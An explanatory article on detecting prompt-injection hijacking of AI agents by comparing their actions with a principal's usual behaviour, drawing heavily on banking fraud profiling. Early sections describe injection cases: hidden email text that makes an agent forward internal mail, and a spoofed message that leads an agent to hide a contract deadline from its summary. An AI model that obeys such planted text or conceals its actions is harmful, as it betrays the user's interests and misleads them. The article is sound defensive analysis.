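# Detecting hijacked AI agents by comparing their actions with their principal's usual behaviour

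## Agent hijacking and the idea of a personal baseline

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools such as a mail client, a web browser, a file system or a payment service. It uses them on behalf of a person or an organisation, called its principal. The principal gives an instruction in ordinary language, and the agent works out which tools to call and in what order. As it works, it reads a lot of text that the principal didn't write, such as incoming mail, web pages, shared documents and comments in a code repository. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker plants instructions in this content, hoping the agent will treat them as the principal's own. If it does, the attacker has hijacked the agent, which now pursues the attacker's goal with the principal's passwords, contacts and money.

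One proposed defence comes from banking. Card issuers keep a statistical profile of each customer's spending and query payments that do not fit it. An agent's operator could keep a similar profile of what each principal normally has the agent do, called a personal baseline, and flag actions that depart from it. Banks have used this method for decades, so their record is a natural place to look for its strengths and limits.

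### How planted text takes over an agent

Suppose a freelance translator named Ruth has an assistant that can read and send her mail, edit her calendar and pay bills from her account. She writes to the same thirty or so people, pays five or six suppliers a month, and seldom sends anyone more than a few hundred euros. When she asks the assistant to summarise her inbox, it calls a mail tool, which adds the text of the new messages to the model's context, the running text from which the model produces its next step. Ruth's request is in the same context. Models learn in training to treat a user's request as a command and a stranger's email as information, but they learn this imperfectly, and nothing in the format enforces it.

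Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes the standard case in its September 2026 system card (the safety report that accompanies a model) for Claude Fable 5.1. An email contains hidden text telling the agent to forward the last month of internal messages to an address. When the user asks for a summary, the agent reads the hidden text and, if the attack works, forwards the messages as though the user had requested it. The attacker doesn't need to know who the user is, because they can send the same email to a thousand inboxes and reach every agent that summarises it.

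Ruth may never notice, because she sees the assistant's closing message and few people read the log of tool calls behind it. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition built around this weakness. In 32 of its 41 scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and gave a final answer that hid it. In one scenario, a user asks for urgent emails, and a spoofed marketing message gets the agent to mark an email about a critical contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

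Planted prompts also appear outside competitions, including from large companies. Alibaba Cloud had been sending AI agents prompts to obtain local data and operating instructions, according to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026). The company described the prompts as an anti-abuse measure and said it would stop sending them.

### How often the attacks succeed

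The security company Gray Swan ran the competition with the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 of those attempts succeeded. Success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks succeeded more often against agents that called tools directly, as Ruth's does (4.8%), than against agents that wrote code (2.5%) or operated a screen with mouse and keyboard (3.1%). With repeated attempts, participants found a working attack even against Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios.

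These attackers could read the whole conversation up to the point of attack, and they knew the exact tool call they had to trigger. A stranger writing to Ruth has neither advantage. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound on what a single planted text can do, and warn against taking them as a measure of how often attacks happen in the world.

Gray Swan has kept running the competition, with rounds up to August 2026 according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), and it turns the best attacks into a benchmark. Anthropic reports that attackers on that benchmark succeeded against Fable 5.1 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 1.0% of the time with fifteen. Among other developers' models, the lowest rate after fifteen attempts was 9.2%, and most were between 24% and 53%. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that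 the model did at least as well as its predecessor, Opus 5, on every injection test in the card. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*, reported a similar gain for the small Claude Haiku 5.5.

A low score applies only to the attacks tested. The same September card includes a second trial, in which Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios and then gave it 200 attempts at each. The attacker succeeded in 57% of attempts against Fable 5.1, and in 13% once Anthropic switched on its probes, an extra layer that inspects what tools return before the model acts on it. Every success came through an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, after a safety filter had diverted the request to it. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a hijacking. The successes still count, because users get whichever model the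 filter picks. The 13% rate is closer to what users would encounter, because Anthropic runs the probes in many of its products, but even that rate comes from an attacker trained on the same scenarios used in the test.

Scores also change when the test changes. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported an attack success rate of 2.0% for Opus 5 after fifteen attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark. The September card reports 4.8% for the same model, on a version with nine more scenarios, 670 more attacks and a different set of filters running. OpenAI said in *GPT-Red* (2026) that its latest models had already saturated the commonly used robustness tests, and it trained its own automated attacker to find what those tests miss.

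So the best agents now resist most known attacks, but many others do not, and a determined attacker with enough attempts still gets through. If the 0.1% rate held outside the laboratory, Anthropic's thousand inboxes would yield one hijacked agent on average.

### Judging the action instead of the text

Most defences inspect the agent's input for text that resembles an injected command, which works as long as attackers write that kind of text. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) tested attacks without such text. They wrote 4,200 pairs of business emails, identical except for one clause. In one version, the clause claimed an authority that the user had never given, for instance that company policy had already authorised the assistant to send acknowledgements. In the other, it made a neutral request. Two widely used injection classifiers could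 barely distinguish the versions. Their AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random attack above a random harmless case, was between 0.43 and 0.59, where 0.5 is chance. The classifiers received only the email, which could not show what the user had authorised.

The alternative is to inspect the agent's actions. An attacker can phrase a request in endless ways, but to exploit Ruth's assistant, the attacker must get it to do something, such as send a file, move money or delete a record. Anthropic already uses a classifier that blocks potentially dangerous tool calls, alongside the probes on incoming text. In its browser tests, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in 2.6% of attempts without safeguards, and in none across 110 scenarios with both layers on.

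That classifier looks for danger. The personal baseline looks for unfamiliarity. Let $H$ be the record of what a principal has had the agent do, and let $a$ be the action the agent now proposes, described by its tool, recipient, amount, hour and so on. The system computes an anomaly score $s(a \mid H)$, which might be as simple as

$$s(a \mid H) = -\log P(a \mid H),$$

so that an action with a low probability given the record gets a high score. If the score reaches a threshold $\theta$, the system flags the action before the tool call runs. It may then block the action, or demand a step-up check, an extra confirmation from the principal. The email that prompted the action appears nowhere in the calculation, so clever wording cannot lower the score directly. It can only steer the agent towards an action that scores low anyway.

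"Unusual" needs a reference point, though, and two others compete with the principal's own past. The operator can compare the action with what agents of this type do for everybody, which gives a pooled baseline. Or it can set history aside and judge whether the action serves the task in hand. The three often disagree. Suppose Ruth has asked her assistant to go through the new mail and pay whatever is due:

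| Proposed action | Unusual for Ruth? | Unusual for assistants of this type? | Outside the task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacked: forwards a month of mail to an unknown address | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hijacked: pays a supplier's bill into the new account named in a forged email | Yes, new account | No, people pay new accounts daily | No, she asked for bills to be paid |
| Hijacked: marks a contract deadline as read | No | No | Hard to say |
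| Legitimate: pays the deposit on a holiday house, due today | Yes, new payee and large sum | No | No |

The forged bill is the best argument for the personal baseline, since only Ruth's history shows that the supplier has always used another account. The holiday deposit shows the drawback of that baseline. Neither baseline catches the contract deadline, which is a realistic case because Dziemian and colleagues deliberately chose harmful actions close to what the agent was already doing. Their scenarios include a conversation but no long record of the user's past behaviour, so we cannot tell from the competition how many of its 8,648 successful attacks would have looked unusual against such a record.

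Research on agents has mostly used the other two reference points. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) trained several detectors on pooled records of tool calls from five domains. They also tested AlignmentCheck, a released monitor that uses a language model to judge, from the user's request and the agent's actions so far, whether the latest action pursues a goal the user did not set. The monitor does not receive the tools' outputs, so text planted in them cannot reach it directly. None of the detectors they tested compared an action with an individual user's past behaviour.

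### What an alert is worth

Whatever the reference point, the same few numbers describe how well a check performs. The detection rate, $D$, is the share of real attacks that it flags. The false-alarm rate, $F$, is the share of legitimate actions that it flags. The person who receives an alert wants to know something else, namely how likely it is to be real. That is the precision, the share of alerts that are attacks, and it also depends on the prevalence, $p$, the share of all actions that are attacks:

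$$\text{precision} = \frac{pD}{pD + (1-p)F}$$

The numerator is the share of all actions that are attacks and raise an alert. The denominator adds the share that are legitimate and raise an alert. The formula also works for sessions or card payments, provided all the terms use the same unit.

Suppose attackers hijack 20 sessions in every 1,000, a prevalence of 2%, and a detector flags 80% of hijacked sessions and 20% of legitimate ones. It would flag 16 of the 20 hijacked sessions and 196 of the 980 legitimate ones. Its precision would be 16/212, or about 7.5%, with about twelve false alerts for each true one. Abbasi and colleagues calculated that one of their trained detectors would produce 12.2 false alerts for each true one at the same prevalence. That detector had a seemingly respectable AUROC of 0.879, but AUROC does not change with prevalence.

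The real prevalence of hijacking is unknown but probably lower than 2%. It differs from the success rates above, which count only sessions where somebody attacked. If one session in a hundred contained a planted instruction and 1% of those instructions worked, one session in 10,000 would be hijacked. For half its alerts to be real, a detector that catches 80% of hijackings could then raise only one false alarm in about 12,500 legitimate sessions. As models get better at resisting injection, hijackings become rarer, so a larger share of the alerts from the same behavioural check will be false.

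### Impostor and deceived deputy

When a card is stolen, a different person uses the account. The thief does not know where the cardholder shops or how much she usually spends, and wants goods that are easy to resell. A spending profile helps detect the thief because it indirectly tests who is using the card.

A hijacked agent passes any test of identity. The software, credentials and device are the ones Ruth always uses, and she probably started the session herself. The agent is authorised to act for her but has false information about what she wants. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that fixed rules therefore cannot solve the problem. They borrow from privacy theory the idea that whether an action is appropriate depends on its context: who asks, who receives, whose interests are at stake, what kind of action it is, and under what authority. An attacker can lie about any of these to make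 an improper action look appropriate. For example, an email might ask for a travel refund and claim that the department head has approved it. The agent will refuse genuine refunds if it ignores such claims and pay fraudulent ones if it accepts them. When the two researchers aimed an automated attacker at these elements of context, it succeeded against an email assistant 96.7% of the time, compared with under 1% for a fixed set of attacks.

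Their argument is informal, and it assumes that the agent cannot check the claim at the moment of decision. A step-up check addresses that limitation by putting the question to Ruth. A history of her conduct also helps somewhat. The same paper reports that agents were more vulnerable to requests outside their remit when they had no record of past interactions from which to infer what the user had delegated. But such a record shows only what Ruth usually delegates, so it cannot establish whether a particular request is genuine, however odd or ordinary it seems.

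The baseline can still catch the hijacking when the attacker's aim requires something Ruth doesn't usually do, typically involving a new payee or recipient. Banks face a similar problem when a scammer deceives a genuine customer into paying. The analogy with card fraud therefore depends on how much of the banks' success comes from detecting a stranger using the account, and how much from detecting harmful payments made by the real customer.

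## How banks build and score a customer's profile

A bank uses the same process to score a purchase by a thief and a transfer by a deceived customer. It turns each payment into a row of numbers, compares the row with a record of earlier payments, and ranks the results so that a small team of investigators can review the most suspicious ones. The bank feeds their findings back into the system. The methods differ mainly in whether they compare a payment with the customer's own past, a group of similar customers, or frauds that the bank has already confirmed.

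### From one payment to a pattern of spending

A bank can learn little from a single payment about who made it. *Credit card fraud detection using machine learning* (Lucas and Jurgovsky, 2020) describes card data in which each row gives the time, the amount, how the terminal read the card and how the cardholder proved her identity. The row also gives facts about the cardholder, such as her age, country and credit limit, and the merchant's type and country. A €180 pair of headphones looks much the same in this data whether Ruth or a thief bought it.

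The bank therefore adds features that summarise what the account has done lately. Most researchers use the time since the last payment, the number of payments in a period and the total spent in it. They calculate these over several periods at once, because frauds run at different speeds. Someone with a stolen card typically spends as much as possible before the owner notices, as Bolton and Hand (2002), in *Statistical Fraud Detection*, point out. Suppose the headphones are the third purchase on Ruth's card within an hour:

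| Period up to this payment | Payments (usual) | Total spent (usual) | Spending compared with usual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hour | 3 (1) | €520 (€35) | 15 times |
| Day | 4 (2) | €545 (€50) | 11 times |
| Week | 12 (9) | €745 (€250) | 3 times |
| Month | 38 (36) | €1,600 (€1,100) | 1.5 times |

A burst of payments is obvious over an hour but easy to miss over a month, while a fraud that took €20 a day would be easier to spot over the month. According to Lucas and Jurgovsky, researchers have no agreed way of choosing the periods and rely on rules of thumb. They can also count only certain payments, such as those made in the last 24 hours at the same merchant as the new one. Hand's *Mining personal banking data to detect fraud* describes a patent, filed by the company HNC Software in 1992, that already lists profiles of the time of day and day of the week at which a customer uses her card, and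 of her spending in each group of merchants.

The simplest way to use such summaries is to set a limit for each and query any account that exceeds one. Cahill, Lambert and colleagues, who worked on telephone fraud at Bell Labs and Lucent, explain in *Detecting Fraud in the Real World* why this works badly. Honest customers with heavy or odd usage regularly cross the limits, and raising the limits lets more fraud through. Sensible limits also vary with the time of day and the type of account, so an operator can end up maintaining thousands of them. Experienced fraudsters expect limits and stay below them. Setting separate limits for each account helps with the heavy users. For example, a rule might query any international call more than three standard deviations longer than that account's average. But the operator then needs a fraud-free stretch of history for every account (30 days in the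 study that Cahill and colleagues discuss), and a check at the end of each period finds fraud only after it has happened.

Better methods replace the many limits with one score. A high score is only a reason to investigate, because statistical analysis alone can seldom establish fraud, as Bolton and Hand stress. The bank sorts the cases by score, and an analyst investigates those at the top, perhaps by phoning the customer, then labels the payment "fraud" or "genuine". A detection rate can therefore mean either the share of defrauded accounts that the software flags or the share that an analyst investigates, a distinction Cahill and colleagues make. The second share is smaller whenever flagged cases of fraud expire in the queue.

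### Account signatures

Cahill and colleagues designed a profile, the account signature, that would always be up to date. It estimates how likely each kind of call is for one account, given its usual call lengths, hours, destinations and payment methods. A complete description of how these features combine would take too much space. With ten bands of call length, two periods of the day and two directions (incoming or outgoing), it needs 31 separate distributions, or 13 if direction depends on the time of day but not on call length. In one mobile phone system, the team fitted each signature into 200 bytes by dropping combinations that made no difference for most accounts. The signatures of 1.5 million customers took up about 300 megabytes, compared with 33 gigabytes for the raw call records.

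The method carries over to card payments. Let $A_n$ be the list of probabilities that Ruth's signature assigns to different types of shop after $n$ payments. Let $X_{n+1}$ be a list with a 1 for the type of shop she uses next and a 0 for every other type. The new signature is

$$A_{n+1} = (1-w)\,A_n + w\,X_{n+1},$$

where $w$ sets how fast the signature changes. With $w = 0.05$, a type of shop that Ruth has never used before goes from a probability of 0 to 0.05 after one purchase, and to almost 0.10 after a second in a row. A payment made ten payments ago has about 60% of the weight of the latest one. With $w = 0.02$ it has 82%, so the signature is steadier but slower to follow a real change in her habits. This is called exponential weighting, and it needs only the old signature and the new payment, with no search through the archive.

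To score a new event $x$, the system compares two probabilities:

$$C = \log\frac{F(x)}{A(x)}.$$

Here $A(x)$ is the probability of the event under the account's signature and $F(x)$ is its probability under a fraud signature, which the operator builds in the same way from known frauds. Suppose an electronics purchase and a garden-centre purchase each have a probability of 0.01 for Ruth. If electronics make up 20% of fraudulent purchases and garden centres make up 1%, the electronics purchase scores $\log 20$, or about 3.0, and the garden-centre purchase scores 0. The plain score $-\log P(a \mid H)$ from the previous section would rate them the same, because they are equally unusual for Ruth.

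If the signature were updated after every event, a fraud could enter it and make the next fraud look normal. Cahill and colleagues therefore update the signature when the score is negative and leave the event out when the score is high. When the score is slightly positive, they update with a probability that falls as the score rises. Gradual changes in Ruth's behaviour still enter the signature, but more slowly.

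A new account has no signature to update, so the system uses the account's first one or two events to pick a starting signature from patterns among legitimate customers. This also lets the system catch an account that a fraudster opened under a false name. Every event on such an account is fraudulent, so a profile built only from its own history would record the fraud as normal behaviour.

### Peer groups

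Most people spend more than usual in December, but if a profile is built only on Ruth's own past, her extra spending may look peculiar to her. Peer group analysis, which Bolton and Hand proposed in 2001, addresses this by comparing an account with others that behaved like it in the past. If spending rises on all of those accounts this week, Ruth's increase is unremarkable.

Weston, Adams and colleagues (2007), in *Plastic Card Fraud Detection using Peer Group analysis*, tried this on four months of real card data. They described each account's last seven days by three numbers: the average amount, the number of transactions, and the entropy of the merchant types, which is low for someone who uses one kind of shop and high for someone who spreads her spending around. The first three months of data showed which accounts had moved together. Every midnight in the fourth month, the researchers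 compared each account that had been active that day with its 100 closest active peers, using the distance

$$d = \sqrt{(y-\mu)^{T} C^{-1} (y-\mu)},$$

where $y$ holds the account's three numbers, $\mu$ is the average of its peers, and $C$ is their covariance, a measure of how much the peers vary among themselves. A gap of €50 counts for a lot if the peers all spend about the same and for little if they differ widely.

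Weston and colleagues tested whether the choice of peers mattered by also running the method with all the other accounts as one group. The selected peer groups found frauds that did not stand out from the population as a whole. However, when fraud also hits some of the peers, it inflates their covariance and makes a fraud on the target account look less distant from them. To address this, the team kept only the 75% of peers that were closest to their own peer groups at the time.

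The test conditions favoured the method. All of the accounts, about 4,000, had more than 80 transactions and no fraud in the first three months, and 6% of them suffered fraud in the fourth. Bolton and Hand quote an industry estimate that fraud usually affects 0.04% of active accounts a month. Some accounts also have no good peers, and Weston and colleagues propose measuring how closely a group has tracked an account before relying on that group. Still, peer groups are a useful compromise between a personal baseline and a pooled one. An agent's operator could compare Ruth's assistant with those of other freelancers who send a few invoices a week, instead of with every assistant it runs.

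### Banksealer's three profiles

Banks publish little about their detection systems, partly because a description would help criminals evade them. One exception is Banksealer, which researchers at the Politecnico di Milano built with a large Italian bank that then ran it as a pilot. *BANKSEALER* (Carminati, Caron and colleagues, 2015) describes the design in detail. The researchers had nine months of records, including 718,927 transfers by 92,653 customers. That averages fewer than eight transfers per customer over that period, so Ruth, who makes five or six a month, would count as a heavy user.

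Banksealer keeps three profiles of each customer:

- The **local profile** describes her individual payments. For bank transfers it covers the amount, the time of day, the country and internet address she connects from, and the recipient's account and country. For each feature the system stores a histogram, a count of how often each value has occurred.
- The **temporal profile** describes totals over time: how much she sends, and how many payments she makes altogether and on her busiest day. The system sets a threshold for each at her average plus one standard deviation, and adds up the amounts by which she exceeds them. This is meant for the fraudster who makes many small payments, each of them ordinary.
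- The **global profile** reduces her to six numbers, such as her average payment and how often she sends money abroad. The system uses them to group similar customers together and to find the customers who resemble nobody else.

Once a month Banksealer discounts the older counts, so that a habit Ruth has dropped gradually disappears from her profile.

The local profile produces the main anomaly score. Carminati, Polino and colleagues (2018), in *Security Evaluation of a Banking Fraud Analysis System*, write it as

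$$s(t) = \sum_{i} w_i \log\frac{1}{f(t_i)}, \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1,$$

where $t_i$ is the value of feature $i$ in payment $t$ and $w_i$ is the weight of that feature. The frequency $f(t_i)$ is the number of times the value has occurred divided by the number for the customer's most common value. Her most common value therefore has a frequency of 1 and adds nothing to the score, while a value half as common adds $w_i \log 2$.

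A value that Ruth has never used has a frequency of 0, which would make the score infinite. Banksealer replaces the 0 with $k/(1-f)$, where $k$ is a small constant, which the researchers set to 0.01, and $f$ is the value's frequency among similar customers, or in the whole data set if Ruth belongs to no group. The replacement is close to 0.01 if hardly anyone uses the value, and 0.02 if half of all payments have it. A value that is new to Ruth therefore scores a little lower if it is common among other customers.

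Customers with fewer than three transactions have almost no histogram to compare with, so Banksealer scores each of their payments against both their own profile and those of their nearest neighbours, the customers with the most similar global profiles. A new customer has no global profile either, so the system treats all customers as her neighbours. This works poorly against a careful fraudster, because a fraud with common features gets a low anomaly score when compared with the average customer.

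### Scoring a payment to a new recipient

The forged supplier's bill from the previous section illustrates the formula. An email tricks Ruth's assistant into paying €400 into a new account in her own country, in the afternoon, from her usual connection. That evening, Ruth has the assistant pay a €1,200 deposit for a holiday house abroad. In 2015 the researchers gave the internet address and the recipient's account half the weight of the other features, so these two get 0.1 each and the others 0.2 each when the weights add up to 1. The histories below are invented, and the logarithms are natural.

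| Feature and weight | Forged bill: frequency | Adds | Holiday deposit: frequency | Adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount (0.2) | Her usual band: 1 | 0 | New to her, 20% of all transfers: 0.0125 | 0.88 |
| Time of day (0.2) | Her usual time: 1 | 0 | A fifth as common: 0.2 | 0.32 |
| Country of connection (0.2) | Usual: 1 | 0 | Usual: 1 | 0 |
| Internet address (0.1) | Usual: 1 | 0 | Usual: 1 | 0 |
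| Recipient's country (0.2) | Usual: 1 | 0 | New to her, 5% of all transfers: 0.0105 | 0.91 |
| Recipient's account (0.1) | New to everyone: 0.01 | 0.46 | New to everyone: 0.01 | 0.46 |
| **Score** | | **0.46** | | **2.57** |

The only term above zero for the forged bill is $0.1 \times \log(1/0.01)$, or 0.46. The score would have been 0.07 if the assistant had paid the supplier's real account and Ruth had paid that account half as often as her most frequent payee. The forgery therefore raises the score, but the genuine holiday deposit scores more than five times as high as the forged bill. The gap is wider in the list that analysts see, because Banksealer ranks payments by the score multiplied by the amount, which gives 184 for the forged bill and about 3,080 for the deposit.

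The weights are part of the explanation. Carminati and colleagues halved the weight of the recipient's account because it varies so much, and customers do often pay someone new. An analyst could raise it again, but then every first payment to a plumber or a landlord would rank higher too. The other part is that Banksealer scores each feature separately. The researchers accepted this simplification because their data were too sparse to test for dependence, and because an analyst can read separate histograms quickly. As a result, the profile can record that Ruth has never paid this account, but not that this supplier has always used a different one, and the data did not include the supplier's name anyway. A signature with a term for the account given the supplier could record this, and that term would be more useful for detecting a forged bill than all six histograms.

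### Models trained on confirmed fraud

Honest people often do unusual things, so a system that flags whatever is unusual raises many false alarms. The alternative is supervised learning, in which a model learns from past payments labelled as fraudulent or genuine. According to Weston and colleagues, supervised methods are less likely to flag a legitimate payment, while anomaly detection has more potential to adapt when fraud changes. A supervised model needs reliable examples of both classes and, as Bolton and Hand warn, can detect only the kinds of fraud that have happened before.

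Modern card systems combine the two by feeding the customer's history into the trained model. They add features like those in Ruth's spending table to the raw payment data, and the model learns which departures from habit matter. It might learn that a first visit to a shop is usually harmless, but that three electronics purchases in an hour, at fifteen times the usual spending, are usually fraud. According to Lucas and Jurgovsky, this approach works well in commercial use and is common in research. One popular model is the random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote on every payment. Each tree is built on a random part of the data. HNC's Falcon, an early commercial product, used neural networks.

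*Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Carcillo, Le Borgne and colleagues, 2018) describes the daily routine of a system studied with the payment company Worldline. About 0.2% of the transactions in the data were fraudulent. The model scores each transaction on 32 features, and the system raises 100 alerts a day, a number based on how many cases the investigators can handle. The investigators contact the cardholders and record their answers, and the model trains on those answers before the next day's scoring.

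For the harder task of finding defrauded cards, as opposed to single transactions, the system averages two models:

$$P(\text{fraud} \mid x) = w\,P_D(x) + (1-w)\,P_F(x).$$

The first, $P_D$, learns from older transactions whose status the company can reasonably treat as settled. The second, $P_F$, learns from the investigators' few recent answers. The weight of the older evidence is $w$.

The fresh labels are a skewed sample, because investigators call only about payments that the model already ranks as risky. If a new type of fraud scores low, nobody calls about it, so the model gets no label that could teach it to score that fraud higher. The company could use some of its 100 calls on payments whose labels would help the model learn, but many of those calls would reach honest customers while known kinds of fraud went unchecked. Carcillo and colleagues also consider labelling some unchecked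 payments as genuine, which requires no calls. With fraud at 0.2%, only about two of 1,000 randomly selected payments would be mislabelled.

### Late labels and changing habits

Labels come from cardholders as well as investigators. Cardholders dispute payments they don't recognise on their statements, which brings in frauds that no alert caught. Labels from both sources take time to arrive, and some are wrong. Fraud that nobody notices stays in the data as genuine, and some customers report legitimate payments as fraud. Lucas, Portier and colleagues (2019), in *Dataset shift quantification for credit card fraud detection*, put the delay from manual checks at about a week. They left a seven-day gap between their model's training and test data because a working bank would not yet have labels for those days.

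Behaviour changes in the meantime. The same researchers measured this change in Belgian card payments made in shops over 92 days in 2015. For every pair of days, they trained a random forest on 20,000 payments from each day, then tested how accurately it identified which of the two days other payments came from. Higher accuracy meant the two days differed more. The days fell into four groups that matched the calendar almost perfectly: ordinary working days, Saturdays with most Fridays, Sundays with public holidays, and weekdays in the Easter school holidays.

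Adding the type of day to the fraud model improved it only slightly. The area under its precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all detection rates, rose from 0.199 to 0.204 on average but fell in two of the five test weeks. Lucas and colleagues say this gain might disappear in a system with better features, such as the spending totals described above.

Drift of this kind changes which payments are common without changing which are fraudulent. Ruth's signature can adapt to her new habits immediately because it needs no labels. New tactics by fraudsters are harder to handle because they change how likely a given payment is to be fraudulent. A supervised model can learn a new tactic only after someone has confirmed examples of it, so for the first week or so the bank depends on what the old model and the anomaly scores catch.

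### Who would label an agent's actions

To train such a model for agents, an operator would first need confirmed hijackings. The nearest equivalent of the investigator's phone call is a step-up check, which asks Ruth to confirm an action and uses her answer as the label. But these labels would be skewed in the same way as Worldline's, because Ruth would see only the actions that the system had already flagged as suspicious.

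Disputes would help with payments, which appear on a bank statement, but much less with an agent's other actions. Ruth gets no monthly list of the messages her agent forwarded or the emails it marked as read, and a hijacked agent may not mention them. If she misses a contract deadline as a result, she may blame her own carelessness or an ordinary mistake by the assistant. The operator would then record a successful hijacking as normal behaviour.

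Even an honest answer can produce the wrong label. In the card data that Lucas and Jurgovsky describe, investigators mark a transaction as fraud only when someone other than the rightful cardholder made it. If asked about the forged bill, Ruth would truthfully say that she told the assistant to pay what was due. She would discover the mistake weeks later, when the real supplier asked for its money.

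An operator could get around the shortage by staging attacks on its own agents and labelling the results. Banksealer took a similar approach because the bank knew of no frauds in the data. The researchers worked with the bank's experts to write realistic frauds and inserted them. Staged attacks supply as many labels as the operator wants, without the delay, but they cover only the attacks its testers have thought of and don't show how common each kind is in real use.

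## How much card and account fraud is caught

Banks have plenty of confirmed frauds to learn from. British banks alone recorded 3.81 million cases of unauthorised fraud in 2025, according to the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* from UK Finance, the industry's trade body. In unauthorised fraud, someone other than the account holder makes the payment, usually with a stolen card or card details. Spending profiles are best suited to this kind of fraud. But official statistics cover all of a bank's defences together, so measuring what the profiles add requires studies that compare detectors on the same accounts.

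### Fraud as a share of payments

The *2025 Report on Payment Fraud*, by the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank, uses figures from payment companies across the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). It puts fraud at 0.002% of the value of all payments in 2024. The rate for cards was much higher, at 0.033% of value. About 17 million of 111 billion card payments were fraudulent, or 0.015%. Fraudsters made about nine tenths of the fraudulent card payments themselves, measured by value, so the card figures mostly describe impostors.

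Fraud accounted for 0.091% of the value of remote card payments, such as online purchases, but only 0.007% of the value of payments made in person. In the UK, card fraud of all kinds came to 5.7p per £100 spent in 2025.

These percentages measure the fraud that succeeded. A low rate could mean that banks catch most attempts, or that thieves make few of them. To tell the difference, we need to know how much fraud the banks stopped.

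### What "70p in every £1" means

UK Finance publishes an estimate of this. In 2025, it says, banks prevented 70p of every £1 of attempted unauthorised fraud. Its tables show that this is the value of prevented fraud divided by the sum of prevented fraud and losses:

| Type of fraud, 2025 | Prevented | Lost | Share prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards | £1,333.3m | £594.9m | 69% |
| Online, mobile and telephone banking | £240.2m | £104.4m | 70% |
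| Cheques | £107.4m | £4.1m | 96% |
| **All unauthorised fraud** | **£1,680.9m** | **£703.4m** | **70%** |

The share of attempted unauthorised fraud that is prevented, measured by value, has changed slowly. UK Finance put it at about two thirds in 2017. It was 61.5% in 2022 and 64% in 2023, according to Which?'s *Fraudsters stole £1.17bn from victims in 2023*. For the first half of 2026, Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) gives unauthorised losses of £343.5 million, and BriefTea's *UK fraud losses reach £659.5m in six months, up 8%* gives £810.5 million prevented, which means 70% of the attempted value was prevented.

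This figure is a share of money, whereas a detection rate is a share of fraudulent payments or defrauded accounts. Suppose a thief with Ruth's card details buys two €40 vouchers and then tries to buy a €300 phone. The bank declines the phone purchase and blocks the card. It has prevented 79% of the attempted fraud by value but caught only one of the three fraudulent payments. If we count cards, it has caught one out of one. UK Finance would still record Ruth's card as a case, because the thief got away with €80.

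Thieves seem to be taking smaller amounts from more people. The average loss per case of card fraud in the UK fell from £410 in 2015 to £158 in 2025. Total card losses were slightly lower in 2025 than in 2016, but the number of cases rose from 1.8 million to 3.8 million. A bank that stopped every large fraudulent payment but missed every small one could report preventing a high share of fraud by value, even though most targeted customers lost money.

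It is also unclear how much a failed attempt should count. If the thief tries to buy the same €300 phone in three more shops, the bank has prevented either €300 or €1,200 of fraud, depending on how it counts. UK Finance leaves unsuccessful attempts out of its case numbers, so those numbers can't settle the question. The share of fraud prevented can also rise when banks stop less fraud, if losses fall faster. In online, mobile and telephone banking, it rose from 65% to 70% in 2025 because the value prevented fell by 10% while losses fell by 27%. The share also leaves out legitimate payments that banks declined by mistake.

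### Chips, passcodes and lists of stolen cards

UK Finance's total for prevented fraud, even if it were exact, wouldn't show how much each defence stopped. It combines payments declined because they didn't fit the customer's profile with those that failed because the thief lacked the PIN, couldn't supply a code sent to the customer's phone, or used a card number the bank already knew was stolen.

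Profiles do not necessarily account for all of the £1.2 billion of fraud that banks prevented. A comment that UK Finance published alongside its 2024 report gave them credit for the whole total, citing it as proof that transaction profiling, device analysis and behavioural biometrics (checks on how a person types or handles a device) can stop fraud early.

Other controls have made a large difference. According to Action Fraud, then the UK's national fraud-reporting centre, British card fraud peaked in February 2002 at 18.9p per £100 spent. The rate has since fallen by 70%. HNC filed its patent for customer profiles ten years before the peak, so the invention of profiling can't explain the fall, although later improvements to it may have helped.

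Chip cards explain part of the fall in card fraud losses. A criminal can copy a card's magnetic stripe onto a fake card, but the fake won't work at a terminal that requires a chip. UK losses to counterfeit cards fell from £36.9 million in 2016 to £4.7 million in 2025, and UK Finance attributes the long decline to the spread of chips. Losses to fraudulent remote purchases, which don't use the chip, fell only from £432.3 million to £423.5 million over the same period. Banks used profiles to look for both kinds of fraud, so profiling alone probably doesn't explain the steep fall in counterfeiting losses. The comparison is imperfect, though, because people now shop online much more.

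For remote payments, European law requires strong customer authentication, which means at least two independent proofs of identity, such as a password and a code sent to a phone. Within the European Economic Area (EEA), the fraud rate for card payments in 2024 was twice as high without this check as with it. Where the merchant's payment company was outside the EEA, it was three times as high.

These ratios don't measure the effect of authentication directly, because companies choose which payments to exempt. For bank transfers, the fraud rate was higher with strong authentication than without. The EBA and ECB explain that companies usually apply it to larger or riskier transfers and exempt safer ones, such as transfers between a customer's own accounts. Criminals also get around it by tricking customers into giving them passcodes. UK Finance still credits passcodes with reducing the average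 loss per case.

Banks can also use shared lists of stolen cards to prevent fraud. In 2025, UK Finance's intelligence unit sent 2.77 million compromised card numbers to the banks that had issued them. If a bank replaces a card before a thief uses it, there may be no attempted payment to count as prevented. If the thief does try the old number, the bank can decline the payment without looking at the customer's habits.

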